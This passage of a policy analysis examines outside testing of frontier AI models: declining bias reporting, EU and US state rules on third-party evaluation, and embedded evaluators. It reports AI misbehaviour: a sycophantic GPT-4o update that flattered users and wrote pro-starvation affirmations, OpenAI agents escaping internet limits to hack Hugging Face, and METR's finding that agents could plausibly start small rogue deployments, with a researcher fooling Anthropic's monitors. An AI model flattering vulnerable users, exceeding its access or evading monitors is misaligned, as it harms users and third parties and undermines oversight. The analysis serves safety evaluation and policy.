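| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
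| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek, which failed the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment, scored higher than Anthropic here, mainly because of what it disclosed about costs and privacy. Anthropic did slightly better on bias and sensitive content, so the overall average is a poor measure of how carefully a company tests for harm to users.

### Why developers report less than they did

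Reporting on environmental impact has fallen furthest, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied. The early figures come from only a handful of models, and the mix of developers has changed since. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

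In interviews, one employee of a for-profit developer said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and that the company downplays it because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies that fear looking bad report nothing. Others said that bias depends heavily on context, that good tests for it are scarce, and that nonprofits lack the staff to run them.

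Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because it is easier to define. One interviewee added that companies worry about their reputations, and that toxic output, unlike bias, is already part of corporate risk management. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

None of these reasons involves catastrophic risk. If biosecurity work had left developers no time to report on bias, someone in the ten long interviews would probably have mentioned it. The sample is small, but it suggests that politics, reputation and cost explain the decline in reporting better than a focus on catastrophic risk does. These factors may not explain the choice of outside testers, which the researchers did not study directly.

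### The reports that did not fit

Reuel and colleagues looked at reports by evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which had worked with developers. They excluded all of these reports from their data because the evaluations concerned other domains, such as biosecurity.

This was a reasonable decision for their study. Still, researchers looking for tests of social harms searched the work of the best-known invited evaluators and found nothing to include. Developers mostly don't invite the people who study bias to test unreleased models.

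Some invited outsiders look at social harms, including OpenAI's individual red-teamers and Microsoft in its review of GPT-5.

Another limit of the study is that its scores measure how fully a test was reported, not how good it was. They therefore show only that third parties explain their tests better, not that they run better ones. The researchers give the example of a bias test that recognises only two genders. A developer that published every detail of this test would score 3, while one that ran a far better test but reported only that it had done so would score 1.

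None of the seven subjects focuses on users' mental health, although this became the most contested present-day harm while the researchers were collecting their data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

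The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores those answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

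Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used before a release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and in this case the user was the person at risk.
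- Staff who chatted with the model before release did not name sycophancy as a problem, though some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than these staff members' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version of the model on the Monday.

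OpenAI does not mention any outside tester for this update. METR and Apollo Research had tested GPT-4o in 2024, but for autonomy and scheming, and OpenAI had since made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's practice was to invite outsiders to attack its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be so subtle that it did not announce it. Outsiders were therefore excluded by two separate choices, since they had not been asked to test this subject or given this version.

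A suitable test would have taken little work. An evaluator could have shown the model a terrible business plan or an angry message to a relative, asked for its opinion, and compared the answers with the previous version's. The evaluator would have needed access a few days before release, but no virologist and no version of the model without safeguards. The test might not have changed the outcome, since OpenAI already had a warning and overrode it. But an increase in flattery measured by an outside organisation is harder to dismiss than a colleague's feeling that something is off.

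OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to give early access to some ordinary users who volunteer to give feedback. None of these changes involves an outside evaluator.

### Users' mental health

The episode made OpenAI realise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had not been a primary focus. OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August, so nine outside groups tested a model for which OpenAI itself lacked an adequate test in this area. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to strengthen.

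The new tests arrived in October with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They use more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and an automated grader checks whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's guidelines:

| Area | August version of GPT-5 | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
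| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27% does not mean the August model failed most people in distress, but it does show a serious weakness that the published results of outside testing had barely mentioned. The nearest thing to a warning was the brief comment on distressed users in Microsoft's review.

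OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the proportions still held, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people.

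These figures show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT but don't measure how many it harms. A person who mentions suicide to a chatbot may have been suicidal already, and a good answer could help. The lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence about individual cases. By February 2026 a court in California had combined some of them into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

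### Advisers and evaluators

OpenAI has two groups of outside experts on wellbeing, but neither is an external evaluator. It announced one of them in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The members are researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, who advise the company and help define healthy interaction with AI. For example, OpenAI consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions.

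In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on a planned "Adult Mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They feared that it would encourage unhealthy dependency and that minors would get around the age limit. OpenAI had already told them that it intended to go ahead. In March it postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming.

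An evaluator could have measured the risk to minors that worried the council. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age detection at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, the system could treat millions of them as adults. Unlike an adviser, an outside organisation with access to the system could have checked this figure, found out which teenagers the system missed, and published the result.

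The other group, the Global Physician Network, does work closer to evaluation. It has nearly 300 doctors and psychologists, and more than 170 of them worked on the October update. Some wrote ideal answers, while others rated the safety of the answers models gave. They judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. Two clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

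OpenAI recruited the clinicians who graded these answers, defined good and bad behaviour, and published the results. Some members of the network had also helped write the answers the model learned from. The clinicians, whom OpenAI describes as independent, may well have judged honestly, but their grading supplements OpenAI's own evaluation rather than independently checking it. OpenAI draws a similar distinction by listing the council and the network as advisory groups, separately from its third-party assessments.

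Anthropic has similarly worked with ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines, on how Claude should respond to people in crisis. It has also sought guidance from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Both organisations influence how Claude is meant to behave, but Anthropic does not describe either as testing whether it behaves that way.

### The search for an outside test in 2026

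The developers' own tests have improved considerably. An Anthropic system card from February 2026 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and political bias. OpenAI reports separate tests of GPT-6 Astra for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six.

Some of these results are unflattering, and the companies deserve credit for publishing them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai, and said it was working on a fix in training. The new instructions don't apply to people who use the model through another company's app, and an outside evaluator might have asked how many people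 do.

Anthropic (2026) also tests whether its models treat political views fairly. It gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as a case for a healthcare policy from a Democratic and a Republican point of view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated the two sides with similar care in 97.9% of pairs when developers used it without added instructions. However, the grader was another Claude model, which could share the biases of the model it judged. Anthropic has published the test, so anyone can repeat it with a different grader.

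Outside tests of wellbeing before a release are much harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives the named testers for four leading models:

| Model | Outside testers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Cyberattack, misalignment |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK institutes | Deception, biology, cyberattack |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation |
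| Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and three others | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, scheming, cyberattack, biology |

This table lists no evaluator as testing for bias or effects on mental health. Scale AI's work on harmful requests may have included some about self-harm, but the Institute does not say. Google comes closest to testing social harms, because its outside evaluators looked at radicalisation, extremism and damage to democracy as part of its tests for manipulation.

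Outside organizations have the expertise to test for these harms. The nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) has rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI "Unacceptable" as mental health support for teenagers, though it assessed products that were already public. In May 2026 mpathic, a company founded by clinicians, launched a benchmark of how leading models handle high-risk conversations. The company says in its press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), that it works directly with leading AI labs. It may therefore have tested an unreleased model, but it does not say so in the release, and no developer in the table names mpathic.

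The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2026) argues that every new model should be stress-tested for harm to patients before the public can use it, and that existing models should be tested too. By late 2026, developers were doing some of this testing themselves, but none of the four in the table had named an outside evaluator that did it for them.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

The strongest defence of the present arrangement is that some evaluators depend more than others on developers for access. Anyone with an account can study bias in a public model, whereas biology evaluators usually need early access to a helpful-only version. If a developer can support only a few outside teams before a release, it makes sense to choose those that could not do their work otherwise. The Future of Life Institute adds that independent review matters especially in fields like biosecurity, because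 a company can cite the danger of publishing as a reason to reveal little.

This argument is convincing for bias, which tends to persist from one version to the next, but less so for a fault like the one in GPT-4o. Most users had that version for only a few days, far less time than an academic study takes. An app can also disappear during testing, as one with over 250,000 users did from Apple's App Store in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing it and four other mental health apps. Outsiders can study a public product only while it is available, when people are already relying on it.

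The other common defence is that biological risks are more severe. That justifies spending more on biology than on sycophancy, but not spending nothing on outside tests of sycophancy, which cost much less. The two kinds of test hardly compete for staff, since they need different specialists, such as virologists for one and clinical psychologists for the other. They do compete for the developer's attention in the last weeks before a release, but a developer already working with eight outside teams could probably manage a ninth.

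Harm to users could also reach OpenAI's own threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a thousand of the 1.35 million people a week who may be planning suicide, that would be 1,350 people every week. Nobody has shown that the rate is anything like this, and the overall effect could even be good, but the uncertainty is a reason to measure the risk. Spreading the harm over many separate homes would not make it smaller.

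Outsiders cannot assess some present-day harms, however many of them want to. Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody outside a company can establish how much energy it used in training or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned these workers, and third parties could supply almost none of the missing information. Developers can lack information too. One interviewee complained that some firms that rent out computing power won't disclose the zip code of their data centre, which makes it difficult to work out the emissions.

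Only OpenAI can read enough conversations to estimate how many of its users are in mental distress. Because such conversations are so rare, even a low error rate can distort the estimates. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages would produce a figure of that size even if no user were ill. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

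A methodology review would help much more here than an invitation to test the model. Reviewers could examine the detector, check samples of anonymised conversations that it did and didn't flag, and say how far to trust the estimate. OpenAI arranged a review of this kind for gpt-oss. Reviewing conversations would be more delicate because of users' privacy, though OpenAI already has to deal with that problem internally.

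## Laws that require outside testing

A developer can usually leave a domain out of its outside testing without violating its own framework, because the framework lets it choose which domains to include. The European Union and three American states have now written rules on outside evaluation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most demanding. It lists four risks that a company must always assess and calls for outside evaluators to test for each, with two exceptions.

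California and New York require companies to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. Illinois also requires an annual audit, but the audit checks whether a company has obeyed the law and doesn't include testing its models. Compliance with the federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, and the order covers only hacking ability.

### How a company identifies risks under the EU Code

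The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The experts assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

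Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, so a company that does not sign has no duty under the Code to bring in an outside evaluator.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, sets out how a company identifies its risks:

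1. The company lists risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on examples such as public mental health, discrimination, privacy and concentration of power, and take past incidents into account.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to highly advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.
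3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks, whatever its own analysis found.

The first of the four is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The third is cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do.

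Step 4 limits which risks a developer can leave out. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and stopped tracking nuclear risk, but a company that follows the Code must assess both.

The mandatory list in the first draft, from November 2024, also included large-scale illegal discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. In the final text, automated research falls partly under loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models. Discrimination became one of the examples for step 1.

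A company can easily drop discrimination from its list of risks at step 3. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so the company can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could make much the same argument about the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. It also has a reason to keep its list short, since every risk it identifies brings more work, including a search for an outside evaluator.

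### The duty to use outside evaluators

For each identified risk, the company must evaluate its model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, independent external evaluators must also evaluate the model "with regards to the systemic risk", with two exceptions.

The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no other good reason, such as another known difference between the models, to think the risk has materially increased.

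This exception will rarely cover a company's most capable new model, but it may often cover a smaller, cheaper one. Its weakness is that the reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, if the company has no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore compare a new small model with GPT-4o, even though the GPT-4o system card reports no outside test of persuasion.

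The second exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start searching early and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. A company using this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also sets fairly demanding standards for outside tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested and must not depend on the company financially. They should get adequate access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests; by comparison, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

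After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and its least restricted version, unless the first exception applies. The company selects these evaluators using criteria it publishes, and their access is for studying the systemic risks it has identified. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published contract terms, however, require OpenAI's written approval for publication.

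### Whether testing one domain is enough

The Code's wording strongly suggests that the duty applies to every identified risk. The company must analyse "each identified systemic risk", and model evaluations are part of that analysis. Appendix 3.5 refers to "the systemic risk" in the singular. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to one risk at a time, which would make little sense if one outside test in any domain were enough. A company that hired only a biology evaluator would therefore break its commitment on the other three specified risks unless an exception covered each of them.

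Summaries of the Code can obscure this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the duty as having evaluators assess models "for systemic risk", which readers could take to mean a single general assessment.

The reporting rules are weaker than the duty to use outside evaluators. Before release, the company normally sends a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain which exception applied. If at least one did, the rule on external reports requires the company only to explain why that evaluator was qualified. A company with an outside evaluator for biology but none for manipulation could comply with this rule without explaining why it had none for manipulation.

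Other rules partly make up for this. A company must justify any use of the exception for similarly safe models and describe the access it gave to outside evaluators. An official could compare that description with the list of risks and ask about any that are missing. The public might not be able to, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

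The four categories are broad, which gives developers more room to choose what outsiders test. The first category would include both SecureBio's work on viruses and a classified test of nuclear knowledge, though neither can replace the other. Loss of control includes both deception and self-improvement. OpenAI could cite Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 for deception as outside testing for loss of control, even though the model's system card lists no outside test of self-improvement. The Code requires companies to develop scenarios for each risk, but it does not require outside testing of every scenario.

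### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Officials' power to evaluate models could influence which risks are tested more than the Code does. If officials suspect that a company has neglected manipulation, they could test for it themselves without waiting for the company to invite outside evaluators.

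Staff are the main constraint. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK institute does, with a faster hiring process and much higher pay than is usual in government.

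The first cases concern containment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including this kind of internal testing. On 4 December, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations over the incidents.

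None of these reports mentions a missing outside test. A case about one would be a good way to establish whether the Commission also thinks the duty applies to every risk.

### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois modelled their laws largely on it. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The rules on outside evaluators apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

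California's *SB 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new model, the developer must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which it can do in a system card. The law does not require the developer to involve any evaluators, and it does not specify whether the summary must name them or list the domains they tested.

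A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
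- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition requires much less severe harm than OpenAI's, but it covers only certain ways of causing that harm. A model that helps a criminal gang plan and run a cyberattack may fall outside the second item because the gang is supervising it. The definition covers manipulation only if it is part of a crime the model commits unsupervised, such as extortion or fraud. It doesn't cover attempts to swing an election or harm that builds up through millions of separate conversations.

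The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and requires the same two disclosures about third parties. Its one addition here is that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. The bill originally required third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law omits them. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

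Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk and disclosure rules match those in California's law, but it also requires an annual audit.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four specified risks, plus any the company identifies | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evading control | Same as California | Same as California |
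| Disclosure about outsiders | Evaluators' reports, their access and the reasons for choosing them, to the AI Office | General approach, and extent of involvement for each model, to the public | Same, with the approach "in detail" | Same as California |
| Outside test required | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No | No |
| Compliance audit required | No | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The state laws can still make a voluntary promise of outside testing binding, because they require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In New York, a developer that violates its framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible" would be hard to enforce, and a cautious lawyer might advise other companies to copy that wording. xAI stopped promising outside tests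 of its safeguards, which would have avoided this kind of liability.

All three laws also require a developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so a developer that removed a risk domain would at least have to give a reason.

### Why the Illinois audit is not a test

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, requires an independent audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section covers the developer's framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, as well as the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

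A developer's framework might say that the developer invites outside tests when it considers them appropriate. If the developer then released a model after outside testing for biology alone, and accurately said so, an auditor could confirm that the framework exists, that the biology test took place and that the published summary is true. The developer could pass the audit without the auditor learning whether the model deceives its users or can copy itself. A developer that used no outside evaluators could also pass if its framework allowed this and it reported the fact honestly.

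Outside evaluators test a particular version of a model, ideally before release, whereas auditors examine the company once a year. OpenAI released several major models in 2026. If an auditor discovered in December that a test promised for March had not taken place, customers might have been using the model for nine months.

Descriptions of the law do not always distinguish between auditing AI models and auditing developers' compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", while Levi and colleagues write more accurately that a third party must audit developers' compliance.

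The audit is still valuable because the auditor sees unredacted documents and can catch a developer that exaggerates its outside testing, which the public usually cannot do. When xAI mentioned "third-party testing" of Grok 4 without explaining it, an auditor could at least have checked that the test existed and that xAI described it fairly. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

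### A model tested only for biology and cyberattack

A hypothetical large developer is about to release its most capable model yet in Europe and in all three states. One outside firm has tested the model for biological risks, and another has tested it for cyberattack risks. Nobody outside the company has examined the risks of manipulation or loss of control.

If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must evaluate the two missing risks, loss of control and manipulation, and have outsiders evaluate them too. It cannot easily use the exception for similarly safe models, because this model is more capable than the last. If it has not approached METR and Apollo Research, it would struggle to show that it could not find an evaluator for loss of control. It might try and fail to find one for manipulation. It could then release the model if it still judged the risk acceptable after allowing for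 the missing test.

The developer would have to include its own results on both risks in its report to the AI Office. It would not have to explain the gap under the rule on external reports, because two outside evaluators had taken part.

In California, loss of control could count as a catastrophic risk because the model might evade its developer's control. The developer must therefore describe how it assesses capabilities that could lead to this, and summarise any assessment it made under its framework. It must also disclose the extent of outside involvement. A statement such as "Outside evaluators tested the model for biological and cyber risks" would probably meet this requirement, and readers would have to notice for themselves which risks were not tested. The developer would not have to do or disclose anything about manipulation in general.

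New York would require the same, except that the framework would have to explain in detail how the developer uses third parties. The law does not say that the explanation must include how the developer chooses which risks the third parties assess, but a regulator might reasonably expect it to.

In Illinois, the disclosures would be the same as in California. From 2028, an auditor would also check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor should report a missing outside test for loss of control as a deviation only if the framework had promised one. The auditor would have no reason to look into manipulation unless the developer had chosen to include it in the framework.

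So only the Code would require the developer to seek the two missing tests, and only if the developer had signed it.

### Carrying out California's law

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the expert report that the law draws on, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding.

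*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, is more favourable. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own methods of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

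The study describes the law as a critical first step, but says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It also calls on the state to ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. For that last risk, SB 53 already requires regular summaries of the dangers from internal use, but these go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and need no outside review.

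The study identifies the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an open choice. That choice could affect which domains outside evaluators test, without a new law. California could encourage developers to report outside involvement separately for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and to write "none" where there was none. This would take very little work and would make gaps like the one in the example easy to see. It would not help with manipulation, which is mostly outside the law's definition.

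The study's contributors know the subject well, and some have since joined the organisations concerned. One writer went to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves. They do not show that it is biased, but readers should know about them when weighing its recommendation to trust companies to design their own safeguards.

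### Whether there are enough evaluators

The most practical objection to compulsory testing is that too few qualified evaluators exist. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature later dropped the audit requirement. The EU Code addresses the same shortage with an exception for developers that search for qualified evaluators but fail to find any.

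A rough calculation suggests how serious the shortage might be. Suppose ten companies follow the Code, each releases four models a year that need full evaluation, and outsiders test each model for all four specified risks. That makes 160 evaluations a year. If each takes 20 business days, a team that did nothing else could complete about 12 a year, so the work would require about 13 full-time teams, or three to four for each risk.

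That is more than the present specialists could comfortably manage, but not far more. Biology, cyberattack and loss of control each have at least one private specialist and one government tester. The shortage is probably worst for manipulation, where few evaluators are publicly known, and for nuclear weapons. Government institutes also have no duty to help companies comply with the Code.

The Code's independence requirement worsens the shortage. A small firm that earns most of its income from one developer may not qualify to evaluate that developer's models. Relaxing the requirement would quickly produce more evaluators, but their reports would be less trustworthy.

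The Illinois audit requires somewhat different skills. An ordinary auditing firm could do much of the work if it brought in people who understand AI safety, but it might hire them away from the organisations that test models, at least at first.

A shortage of evaluators is a good reason to phase in a duty to use outside testing, as Illinois has done, but a weaker reason to have no duty. Investors and universities have little reason to fund or train manipulation evaluators while no developer has to hire them. If the AI Office published how often companies used the exception for failed searches, and for which risks, new evaluators would know where to specialise. The office could also reject weak claims of a failed search, such as one from a company that advertised for a manipulation evaluator a month before release and offered too little money.

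## Evaluators placed inside companies in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although none of these laws requires it. Researchers call this an embedded assessment. The evaluators get access to the developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. This access could let them investigate any problem they find, instead of testing only the risk the developer assigned. So far, they have gained considerable freedom over how they investigate, but less over which risks they investigate.

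### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was separate from the UK institute's hacking tests that month. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

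An evaluator usually receives a finished model through an API, shortly before release. The evaluator can give the model tasks and read its answers, but can't see which computers the model could reach during training, whether the developer's monitoring covered them, or what staff did when an alarm went off. Even a perfect measurement of the models' hacking ability would have shown that they could break into a company like Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI's test environment gave them the opportunity.

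Testing just before release is also too late for some risks, as METR argued about GPT-5. Apollo gives the example of a misaligned model that tampers with its successor.

Developers had mostly asked the evaluators what a model could do, so the evaluators had not overlooked anything they were supposed to check. Charnock and colleagues argue that the risk also depends on how a company uses and governs its models internally.

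METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, spent six days on site at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved in the incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their investigation could help explain this one break-in, but it could not show whether OpenAI's other agents were under control.

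### A risk report on four companies

METR had begun to assess whole companies before the incident. METR (2025) planned regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026).

Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards).

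METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company.

Some of the evidence came from the first embedded assessment at an AI developer, in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest thinking in writing, which monitors can read, so METR judged that a model would find the same tricks very difficult.

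METR prefers assessments of this kind because it can repeat them periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. This is a clear improvement for misalignment, which can cause harm before release. Release is still a sensible time to test for a risk that arises mainly when millions of people use a product.

METR chose the subject before the companies joined, so this is the best example of an evaluator choosing its own subject. To get their cooperation, METR let any company withdraw without the public finding out, up until the company approved the private information METR would publish. METR also let companies have such information removed, and mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

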